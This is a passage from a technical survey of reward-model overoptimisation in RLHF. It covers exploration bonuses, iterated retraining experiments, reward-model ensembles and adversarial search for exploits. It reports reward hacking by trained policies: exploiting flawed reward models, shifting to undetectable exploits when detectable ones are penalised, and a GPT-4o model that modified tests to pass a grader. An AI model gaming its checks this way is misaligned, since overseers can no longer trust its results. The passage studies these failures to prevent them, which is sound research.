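The bonus therefore amounts to making the reference answers less likely, which moves probability to other answers. Xie and colleagues' method uses the same idea. Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus when training on a fixed dataset, which makes their method pessimistic.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* criticises this formula. It proves that, under the KL penalty, adding J*(r) to the reward model's training produces the same set of policies as leaving it out. Because the reward's zero point is arbitrary, adding 10 to every score raises J* by 10 without changing the policy, so training can increase the bonus without exploring. Cen and colleagues' condition on the reference answers rules out this shift. The paper acknowledges that practical versions of the earlier bonuses have worked, and it treats them as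 special cases of its own method. Its own bonus must more strongly favour answers that earlier policies rarely wrote.

### What the theory guarantees

Most results bound the regret, which is the total shortfall over T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Cen and colleagues prove a bound that grows roughly like √T, while Wu and colleagues get log T without a bonus. The constants also matter a great deal. Cen and colleagues' bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward model's parameters. This factor is about 163,000 when C is 1 and β is 0.1. If we ignore all other factors, the bound on the average shortfall drops below one point per round only after about 26 billion rounds. Xie and colleagues say that their guarantee avoids this exponential dependence, and it doesn't require the starting policy to write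 good answers often.

Ye and colleagues' theorem covers a setting closer to how developers run the loop, with few rounds and many labels in each. A main policy plays the best answer according to the current preference model, and a second policy, the enhancer, looks for answers that the model is least certain how to compare with the main policy's. The labeller compares one answer from each. The proof relies on the eluder coefficient, which limits how often a model that fits all the earlier labels can be wrong about new answers. If the coefficient is d, the squared uncertainties over all rounds (each capped at 1) add up to at most d. After 2d rounds, at least one round must therefore have had a squared uncertainty of 1/2 or less. In that round, a good fit to the past labels implies a good fit to the new comparisons, and the main policy is close to optimal.

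The theorem guarantees a good policy in at least one round, but not necessarily the last, so the procedure uses a validation set to choose the final policy. With ten rounds and a million candidate preference models, the formula shows that about 357,000 labels per round are enough to keep the shortfall to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and real training may need far fewer.

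All of these results assume that the labeller's preferences are representable, meaning that some setting of the reward model reproduces them exactly. Cen and colleagues assume that the labeller's score is a weighted sum of known features. If no feature records whether a cited source exists, the reward model can't learn to penalise invented sources, however many labels it gets. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume only that their model can represent the preference probabilities, not that a score exists, so a labeller can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No single scale L fits such preferences, so the three brackets don't apply, and the goal becomes a policy that no other policy reliably beats.

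The labeller also has to stay fixed, meaning that a given pair of answers must have the same probability of receiving a given label in round 1 as in round 50. If a developer rewrites the labelling guidelines or replaces the labellers halfway through, the old labels reflect a standard that no longer applies, and a reward model trained on all the labels together may not learn the new one.

Finally, the data must keep covering what the best policy would write, either through a deliberate bonus or through ordinary sampling that is broad enough. The proofs also assume that each round finds the exact best policy for the current model, so the middle bracket is never positive. Training a large network finds that policy only approximately.

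Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete theoretical results exist only for relatively basic settings. Most of their book deals with finite tables of situations and actions, which are closer to the five-answer example than to a language model.

### What exploration adds in experiments

In simulations with ten possible answers, Cen and colleagues' bonus caused slightly more regret than no bonus during the first 100 rounds but less in the long run, as one would expect if exploration leads to worse answers at first and better ones later.

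The largest claimed gain for language models comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated labels from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks, attached to a shared reward model, predicted which answer in each pair the labeller would prefer, and the pair on which they disagreed most went to the labeller. On a request to classify the sentiment of a passage about drinking water, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label mostly reflects a taste in wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

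With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Part of the tenfold gain must come from updating both models continuously, since the version without uncertainty also did much better than the fixed-data baseline. The paper's figure of a thousandfold gain with a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves. The simulated labeller also judged the final policies, so the experiment measures how quickly the policy learns to write answers that labeller prefers. The method uses labels more efficiently, but because the pairs come from answers the current policy wrote, it doesn't make the policy write anything it would otherwise avoid.

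Bonuses that change the policy's own behaviour have had smaller effects on everyday requests. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* compares several in a three-round loop, again with a reward model as the labeller. Without a bonus, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat its starting version on 73.1% of held-out prompts. The paper's three bonuses gave 74.3% to 75.0%. Cen and colleagues' bonus gave 71.6% and Xie and colleagues' 72.4%, both slightly worse than no bonus. On a Mistral model, all the bonuses did at least as well as none, but the largest gain was under 3 points. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

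The same paper reports larger gains on mathematics problems chosen to be hard for the starting policy. The experiment kept only the problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to solve within two attempts, about 12,000 of 17,000, and a program checked the answers. The score was the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it rose from 57.8% without a bonus to between 64.6% and 65.8% with one. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, it rose from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%. Because every training pair already contained one correct and one wrong answer, the experiment is better evidence that a bonus helps a policy learn from rare correct answers than that it helps the loop discover them.

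Performance held up when the bonus term was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main training objective. A larger bonus interfered with learning, and a smaller one made no difference.

### Does random sampling already reach under-rated answers?

Language models sample their answers, so an under-rated answer might eventually come up even without an exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration.

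Wu and colleagues' proof supports the sceptic more than it seems to, because their loop draws one answer in each pair from the starting policy, whose outputs don't depend on the reward model. In the five-answer example, the starting policy writes A a fifth of the time, however badly the reward model underrates it. With these comparisons, run 2 would soon have found A, even with a very small KL penalty. Developers who draw both answers from the current policy lose this protection but could restore it by drawing some answers from the starting policy.

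The protection is weak for answers that the starting policy hardly ever writes. Suppose the labeller gives one answer 1 point and every other answer 0, and the starting policy writes the good answer once in a billion attempts. The best policy multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(1/β), the factor in Wu and colleagues' bound. With β at 0.1, the best policy would write it only about twice in 100,000 attempts, so missing it barely lowers the expected score. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, and the best policy would write it practically every time. The starting policy would still need about a billion attempts to produce it once. Choosing the most informative pair among 16 samples, as Asghari and colleagues do, would shorten that wait by at most a factor of 16.

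An answer with starting probability p and an advantage of Δ points generally matters when Δ is greater than about β log(1/p). The sceptic is right about most answers below that threshold, since the penalty would keep the policy away from them anyway. Above it, the need for a bonus depends on how long the policy would take to sample the answer. An answer that comes up once in a hundred attempts needs no bonus, but one that comes up once in a billion is too rare to wait for.

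These figures assume that a label on one answer doesn't change the scores of others. In practice, a label on a similar answer might teach the reward model to score the good one higher, and the policy could then move toward it gradually. In that case, passive exploration would do better than the figures suggest, which would help explain why bonuses have added so little on everyday requests. Labels on similar answers wouldn't help where good and bad answers look much alike, as a correct proof and a subtly wrong one often do.

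## What repeated retraining achieved in experiments

Researchers retrained reward models during training well before anyone had proved much about this kind of retraining. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the built-in scores. People watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. While the agents trained, people kept comparing clips, and the reward model was retrained on all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks.

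To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, the team also trained reward models only on comparisons from the start of training. The number of labels was the same either way, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program that knew the true score supplied them, so the labels had no mistakes. Agents that relied on early labels alone did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The team explained that an agent reaches different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward, and concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

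Labeling doesn't have to continue at the same rate. In the main experiments, the team asked for labels about half as often after twice as many training steps. The many early labels gave the agent a usable reward model from the start, and the later ones let the reward model adapt to new situations.

### Weekly retraining with human labellers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the loop at Anthropic on language models with 52 billion parameters because reward models became less reliable at high scores. When they tested the reward model only on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Very good answers are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contained few of them.

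The team measured the effect on training by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. This test needs no gold reward but, as the team points out, it can miss errors that both reward models share.

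"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a method called "iterated online RLHF". In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policy, and their comparisons were added to the earlier data to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Because the policy was trained to score highly, its answers were expected to supply the high-scoring examples that the earlier data lacked. The rounds ran roughly weekly for about five weeks and produced 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness.

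Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the earlier data. The team noted that the new models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text. So it ran a second comparison with identical settings and equal amounts of data. The team trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. It trained the other's on about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from the weekly loop and 15,000 from "rejection sampling" (best-of-n sampling with an earlier reward model). Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

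This rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly loop, because rejection sampling also supplies high-scoring answers and needs only one extra reward model. The team also didn't keep the same crowdworkers throughout and thinks their quality probably improved, so some of the later comparisons may have been more careful.

Even after the weekly updates, crowdworkers' preferences didn't match the reward models' predictions. The team attributes a significant part of the mismatch to policies moving away from the reward model's training data. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on the original answers, 70% on rejection-sampled answers and 67% on answers from the weekly loop. The decline fits the team's view that better answers are harder to rank, and it means each new comparison probably contained more noise.

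### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model as the labeller, so they could closely track the gap between reward model and labeller in every round. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million (160 million in some runs), and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, they collected labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

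Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration where they only had the resources for four seeds. They set the KL penalty to 0.0001, so a policy at a KL divergence of 200 lost only 0.02 points of reward. The penalty therefore barely limited how far the policy could move, which makes this a demanding test of the reward model.

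The best configuration kept all past comparisons and restarted the policy from its original version every round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative, but by the fourth they stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains shrank quickly, and most methods improved little after the third round. Every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

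These results suggest that the loop teaches the reward model more than to reject the exploits it has seen. Each round's policy started from the same point and trained for just as long. If the new labels had fixed only the exploits they covered, the policy could have found similar ones, and its gold score would have improved little. However, the test depends on the policy's ability to find exploits, and a larger policy might find some that a 410-million-parameter model can't.

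Average scores can also hide disagreement about the best answers, so Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of scores. They rescaled the reward model's and the gold model's scores to have the same mean and variance, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when two samples come from the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ. In each round, the mismatch was small once the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data. It grew again as the policy moved further from that data, most rapidly in the first round. Retraining shifts the range of answers that the reward model scores reliably, but enough optimisation still takes the policy outside that range.

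A small mismatch on this measure is only weak evidence that the reward model agrees with the gold model, because the measure compares the distributions of their scores, not their scores for each answer. If the gold model scores two answers 1 and 2 and the reward model scores them 2 and 1, the distributions are identical, but the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

The process might not settle even with more rounds of retraining, because the convergence proof in *Performative Prediction* generally doesn't apply to it. Wolf and colleagues note that with PPO, a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. In the five-answer example, lowering C's score from 9 to just under 8 makes the policy switch entirely to D.

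The narrowing gap shows that reward models can come closer to a fixed labeller on the answers that policies reach. It can't show how well the labels match the designer's intent, because the gold model is correct by definition, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The experiment can therefore reproduce run 2 of the five-answer example, where every label was right, but not run 1, where E fooled the labeller.

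### Keeping and losing old patches

Wolf and colleagues also tested discarding old comparisons. Keeping all of them gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round came second, slightly ahead of using the latest round alone.

Keeping all the comparisons helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained this way used comparisons for 4,000 instructions, while the other two used 1,000 each. A fairer test of whether old comparisons preserve old patches is to compare the model trained on a sample from all rounds with the one trained on only the latest round, since both used the same number of labels. The difference between those two was small.

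The experiments didn't reproduce the worst case from the five-answer example, where discarding old labels made the policy alternate between C and D forever. Even reward models trained only on the latest round did much better than those from the first round. This may be because the policy restarted from the same place each time and wrote many similar answers, so the new comparisons covered many of the same kinds of answer as the old ones. A neural network, unlike the lookup table, also generalises from the comparisons it is trained on.

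Developers can also continue training the existing reward model on only the new comparisons, instead of starting each reward model from the same checkpoint, but this can damage the model much more. *FLoRA* (2025) shows this in a robotics task. A robot had learned to close a drawer, and the researchers used a small amount of preference data to adapt its reward model to a new style of movement. The adapted model gave high scores only in a narrow region, and its scores became much worse over a large part of the other situations, which the paper calls "catastrophic reward forgetting". A policy trained on this model learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

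Developers who can't retrain on all the data have some ways to limit how much of its earlier performance a reward model loses. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to the output of newer image generators. It restricts each update to directions that don't conflict with what the model learned from the older comparisons, and reports that the model kept its original performance.

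*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during RLHF without new labels, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. The paper argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers. In its experiments, this method led to a higher final reward. Some of the benefit of retraining may therefore come from focusing the reward model on the kind of answers the policy currently gives. But reweighting can't correct an exploit that resembles nothing in the old comparisons.

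Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70 million parameters, the combinations they tested did no better than the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

### Other models and tasks

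Later experiments with somewhat larger language models had mixed results. *Cooper*, which relies on rule-based checks of mathematical answers, updates the reward model at every training step. A Llama policy with 1 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 38.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Training against a fixed reward model lowered this to 24.8%, while training with an updated reward model raised it to 42.7%. In *Cooper*'s training curves, the fixed reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, just as accuracy on test problems fell sharply. With updates, the scores stayed around 0.5.

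The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates. The fixed reward model had about the same accuracy, but the policy trained against it still collapsed. Accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary answers therefore may not show whether a policy can exploit a reward model.

However, *Cooper* never trains its reward model on the policy's own exploits labeled as wrong. In each new training pair, the good answer is one of the policy's own that the rule-based check accepts, and a second language model writes the bad answer by introducing a mistake into the good one. The experiment therefore shows that continuing to train the reward model can prevent collapse, but it isn't clear why. The policy also didn't need a learned reward model, since accuracy reached 42.2% with the rule-based check alone, only half a point less. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*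 (2026) also makes light, repeated updates to its reward model during training, based on information from the policy.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that retraining can reinforce errors instead of removing them. The policy's answers determine what the reward model learns next, but standard training ignores this and always pursues the current score. The team proposes to reward the policy for

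r(y) − γ (r(y) − U(y)) s(y)

Here U(y) is the answer's true worth, s(y) is how much the answer's own score would change if the reward model were trained on that answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. In the five-answer example, C has a score of 9 and a worth of 4. If γ is 1 and s(y) is 0.2, C's reward drops to 8, while A, with a score of 4 and a worth of 9, rises to 5. The policy shifts away from overrated answers before retraining has lowered their scores, and towards underrated ones.

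The first test was a small simulation with a known true reward, where the reward model was a tiny network trained only on the 50 most recent samples. The ordinary loop moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version found it and stayed there. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model substantially improved the ordinary loop. This fits with the theory of online RLHF, which assumes that the reward model can represent the labeller's preferences.

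The team then ran 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a frozen language model as the labeller. They retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limits how much it could learn from new labels. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, a separate judge model preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the corrected version uses the labeller when choosing which answer to train on, an advantage the ordinary loop doesn't have.

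A second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update. If an answer's score has just fallen, it was probably too high, and the method lowers it further. This version won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. This small advantage shows that the correction helped, but not that the ordinary loop had made the policy worse than it was at the start.

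The disagreement with Wolf and colleagues may be smaller than it seems. In their best configuration, each reward model was fully trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and each policy started afresh. The simulation that collapsed used a small reward model trained only on recent comparisons and a policy that never restarted. Both experiments are small, and neither used human labels.

A further test is whether a repaired reward function can train a new policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes earlier findings that reward functions learned alongside one policy can fail to train another that starts from a different random seed. New policies trained on the paper's repaired functions were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when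 the new policy trained for substantially longer than the one used during the repair, so the paper recommends training both for the same number of steps. Like the mismatch that Wolf and colleagues found at high KL divergence, this deterioration suggests that a repair works up to roughly the amount of optimisation that produced its labels.

### What the policy keeps after a repair

Retraining the reward model doesn't change the policy. A policy that has already learned an exploit will keep using it until further training changes its behaviour, and that training may not work.

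In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, some policies continued from the previous round while others restarted from the original version. The continuing policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The restarted policies improved every round, although their reward models drew on past comparisons in the same way. The continuing policies therefore failed because of what they had already learned, which a better reward model couldn't correct.

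The team attributes this to a loss of variety, because long optimisation makes a policy concentrate on fewer and fewer answers. If a policy gives the same exploit 99.9% of the time and training samples 16 answers per prompt, all 16 will be the exploit in about 98% of cases. The repaired reward model gives them all the same low score, so a method that compares the sampled answers with one another, as *Cooper* does, gets no signal about what to write instead. The KL penalty in this setup measures how far the policy has moved since the round began, so it pulls a continuing policy back towards the overoptimised version.

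A compromise is to restart partway between the last round's starting point and its end point:

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × end of round k−1

This formula applies to the policy's weights. The policy continues when η is 1 and returns to the original when η is 0. Policies that restarted partway improved steadily on average, but runs that had strongly overoptimised still didn't recover. Partial restarts did much better with larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suspect they might eventually match full restarts.

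Full restarts discard the policy's good behaviour along with its exploits. They also weaken the theoretical case for many rounds. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting optimisation into k rounds would raise the gold score, but they assumed that the distance travelled in each round adds up. A policy that restarts begins each round at zero. Policies that continue from the previous round do accumulate distance, but they failed to recover.

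Earlier teams took precautions against the same problem. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models for 200 passes over the first labels before any agent started learning, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy". Bai and colleagues worried that a policy's answers become less varied during training, which would make the next round's comparisons less varied too. So they showed crowdworkers answers from several versions of the policy at once, some from earlier in training and some from earlier rounds.

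A partial repair can also redirect the policy to exploits that the developer can't detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when training penalised only the detectable exploits, policies ended up using undetectable ones at a high rate.

Policies may also carry a learned exploit into tasks that a repair to one reward model doesn't cover. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes research in which models trained on examples of low-stakes reward hacking exploited new environments in new ways, and some misbehaved more broadly.

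Learning to cheat a grader doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on coding tasks with a grader that didn't detect when the model modified the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a comparison model almost never did. Both scored 0% on the paper's main test for broader misalignment. However, a feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active in the cheating model than in the comparison model, though less active than in models that had become broadly misaligned. A developer who fixes such a grader and keeps the same policy should therefore also check for cheating in tasks that the grader doesn't score.

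## Ensembles and adversarial search for exploits

The loops described so far correct a reward model after a policy has exploited it. Developers can also try to catch exploits earlier by training several reward models and distrusting the answers on which they disagree, or by training a second policy to look for exploits and adding its findings to the reward model's training data. Both methods reduce the labeller's work because other models do part of the judging, but sharing the judging helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

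### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning those scores into one reward:

- Take the average.
- Take the minimum, so that an answer scores well only if every model scores it well.
- Take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues subtracted a constant times the variance of the scores, while other teams subtract the standard deviation.

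This invented case reuses answers A to D and the labeller's judgements of them from the five-answer example, and adds scores from three reward models. The last column is the average score minus one standard deviation.

| Answer | Labeller | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum | Average minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.2 |
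| C | 4 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4.0 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9.2 |

If we leave D aside for now, a policy trained on model 1 alone gives C, which model 1 scores at 16 and the labeller at 4. Averaging the models' scores still puts C first, because the 16 outweighs the two sensible scores. The minimum and the penalised average both put B first, which is a clear improvement. Neither picks A, the best answer, because model 3 scores it at only 4. Both rules are forms of the pessimism discussed earlier, and they mark down good answers as well as bad ones when the models disagree.

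Each model scores D 8 to 10 points too high, so the models' scores for it differ little, and it ranks first under all three rules.

Taking the minimum is also a problem because each model's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 20 from all of model 1's scores would not change its predictions, but its score would then always be the lowest, and the rule would pick C, the answer it was supposed to reject. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero.

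### Early results with language models

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward method, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. The team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

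In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the minimum or the penalised average of the ensemble's scores led to no overoptimisation. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and 70% to 75% higher when they were noisy.

The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. With no KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which limited the policy's improvement. The ensembles also improved results beyond the gains from larger reward models and more training data.

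Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a more cautious conclusion, partly because they used human preference data and looked at what the policies wrote. They suspected that reward models built from the same language model would be too alike. To test this, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed at each of three sizes. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, which gave them 25 per task and size.

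On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. On Reddit summaries, the 770-million-parameter models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The models differed much more once someone optimised against them. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the model that picked the answers scored its choices too generously, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower. This gap persisted in larger models. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

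Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. But some exploits survived even in the more varied ensembles. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured summary quality, and assistant models overused formulaic answer formats. In each case, all five reward models gave high scores to the same flaw.

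Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum worked worse than the other rules. The two teams used different tasks, labels and models, so there may be no best rule in general.

### Why the models share errors

We can write model i's score for an answer as

rᵢ(y) = L(y) + s(y) + eᵢ(y)

where L is the labeller's judgement, s is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is an error peculiar to model i. Averaging many models shrinks the eᵢ part, because the individual errors partly cancel. It leaves s unchanged. The disagreement between models depends only on the eᵢ, so a penalty for disagreement can't detect s either.

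Suppose half the variance of each model's error comes from s. An average of three models then has 67% of the error variance of one model, and an average of five has 60%. Adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Optimisation makes the problem worse than these figures suggest, because a policy moves towards the answers with the highest combined scores. Once the ensemble has removed most of the individual errors, the overrated answers that remain are mostly ones like D.

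Some of the errors that ensemble members share come from the comparisons they were trained on. If labellers never saw a long, confident and irrelevant answer, no model learned to reject one. If the preferred answer was usually the longer one, every model can learn to favour length. Changing the seed changes how a model fills the gaps in the data, but the gaps and accidental patterns stay the same. If labellers misjudge some answers, every model learns those mistakes too.

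Reward models can also share errors because they share pretraining data. Pretraining shapes which features of an answer a language model represents easily, and fine-tuning on comparisons mostly reweights those features. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this affects Bai and colleagues' check of one reward model against another. Both models started from the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate how much the policy was exploiting the first.

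Much of the later work reduces the compute that ensembles need, which tends to make their members more alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one reward model with three final scoring layers instead of three separate models. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, a policy trained against this ensemble overoptimised less than one trained against a single reward model. The paper uses three members because earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth.

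*UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce the resources ensembles need, such as averaging the weights of several reward models into one, or giving each member a small set of additional weights. It cites a comparison in which adding these small sets of weights resisted exploitation better than giving each member only its own scoring layer. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such methods had captured only differences in fine-tuning, so they leave errors from pretraining in place. Wolf and colleagues retrained reward models repeatedly and combined those from successive rounds into an ensemble, which helped only when the models were large enough.

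An ensemble doesn't patch the checker in the sense used here, because it gets no new judgements from the labeller. It can stop a policy from exploiting one model's quirks, but it can't learn that D is bad.

### Training a policy to find exploits

In the ordinary loop, the policy finds exploits by accident while it tries to score well. A developer could instead train a separate policy to look for them and send the results to the labeller. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed searching for answers on which the reward model and human labellers disagree. They didn't implement the proposal in the 2016 paper, and paying people to check every candidate would be expensive. Leike and colleagues also listed adversarial training among the possible ways to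 make reward models more reliable, and their point that feedback on past behaviour is only reactive supports using it.

Bukharin and colleagues replace the human labeller with a second reward model. Let r₁ be the reward model they want to improve and r₂ the stand-in. They train an adversary, a policy that starts from an ordinary language model, to maximise

r₁(y) − λ r₂(y)

among answers that r₁ scores above what the starting policy usually gets on that prompt. The constant λ is normally greater than 1, so a low score from r₂ counts for more than a high score from r₁. Without that weighting, the adversary could settle on answers that both models like but one likes more.

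The team then keeps the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers. It pairs each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labels the ordinary answer as better, without using human annotators. In each round, the team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set.

In one test, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Under the stricter of two criteria, an attack succeeded if r₁ scored the answer above average and the gold model placed it among the very worst. The adversary succeeded on 93% of training prompts. A policy trained on r₁ for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 3%, and many of its answers were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. The adversary therefore finds errors that ordinary training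 may take a long time to reach or never reach.

The team also attacked three public reward models with 27 billion to 340 billion parameters. Human annotators judged the adversary's answer worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs they reviewed, although the reward model preferred it. Attacks on one model mostly didn't work on the others, so a developer can't rely on a published list of exploits and needs to search the reward model in use for exploits.

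### When disagreement is informative

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models is a sign of poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary answers, too weak to be a useful sign of quality, and −0.70 on the adversary's answers. Squaring the correlations shows that disagreement accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in gold scores on ordinary answers and 49% on the adversary's.

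This suggests that subtracting disagreement from every reward, as some ensemble methods do, mostly adds noise while the policy is still writing ordinary answers and becomes useful when the policy has moved far from them. Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement only to collect training data, and only where it is very large.

The team stopped after two rounds, when the adversary no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In the gold-reward experiment, their best quality was only slightly higher than with the conventional reward model, so the main gain was stability. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

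About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policies, and larger amounts made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's answers are too similar to one another, so a reward model that sees too many of them overfits. If they are right, the method can cause the failure examined in this report, in which the reward model learns to recognise the known exploits but becomes worse at its other judgements.

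The search also takes a lot of compute. The team reports that ordinary RLHF with 8-billion-parameter models takes 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round trains another policy and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an exploit if all the reward models overrate it. In the three-model example, suppose model 1 is the target, model 2 is the stand-in, λ is 2 and all four answers pass the threshold. The adversary's reward is 6 for C, −9 for B, −12 for D and −16 for A. The adversary finds C, and the patch lowers model 1's score for C to, say, 0, which lowers the adversary's reward for C to −10. The adversary's highest reward is now for B, a good answer, so the search ends. A policy trained on the patched model 1 then gives D, which model 1 scores 10 and the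 labeller scores 1.

The stand-in can also cause false patches. If model 2 had scored A at 2 instead of 12, the adversary's reward for A would have been 4, almost as high as for C. The method could then have labelled A, the best answer, as an exploit, and retraining would have lowered its score. Bukharin and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only extreme disagreements. The high success rates with human judges suggest that false patches were uncommon for at most two of the three public models.

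### Retraining compared with a separate detector

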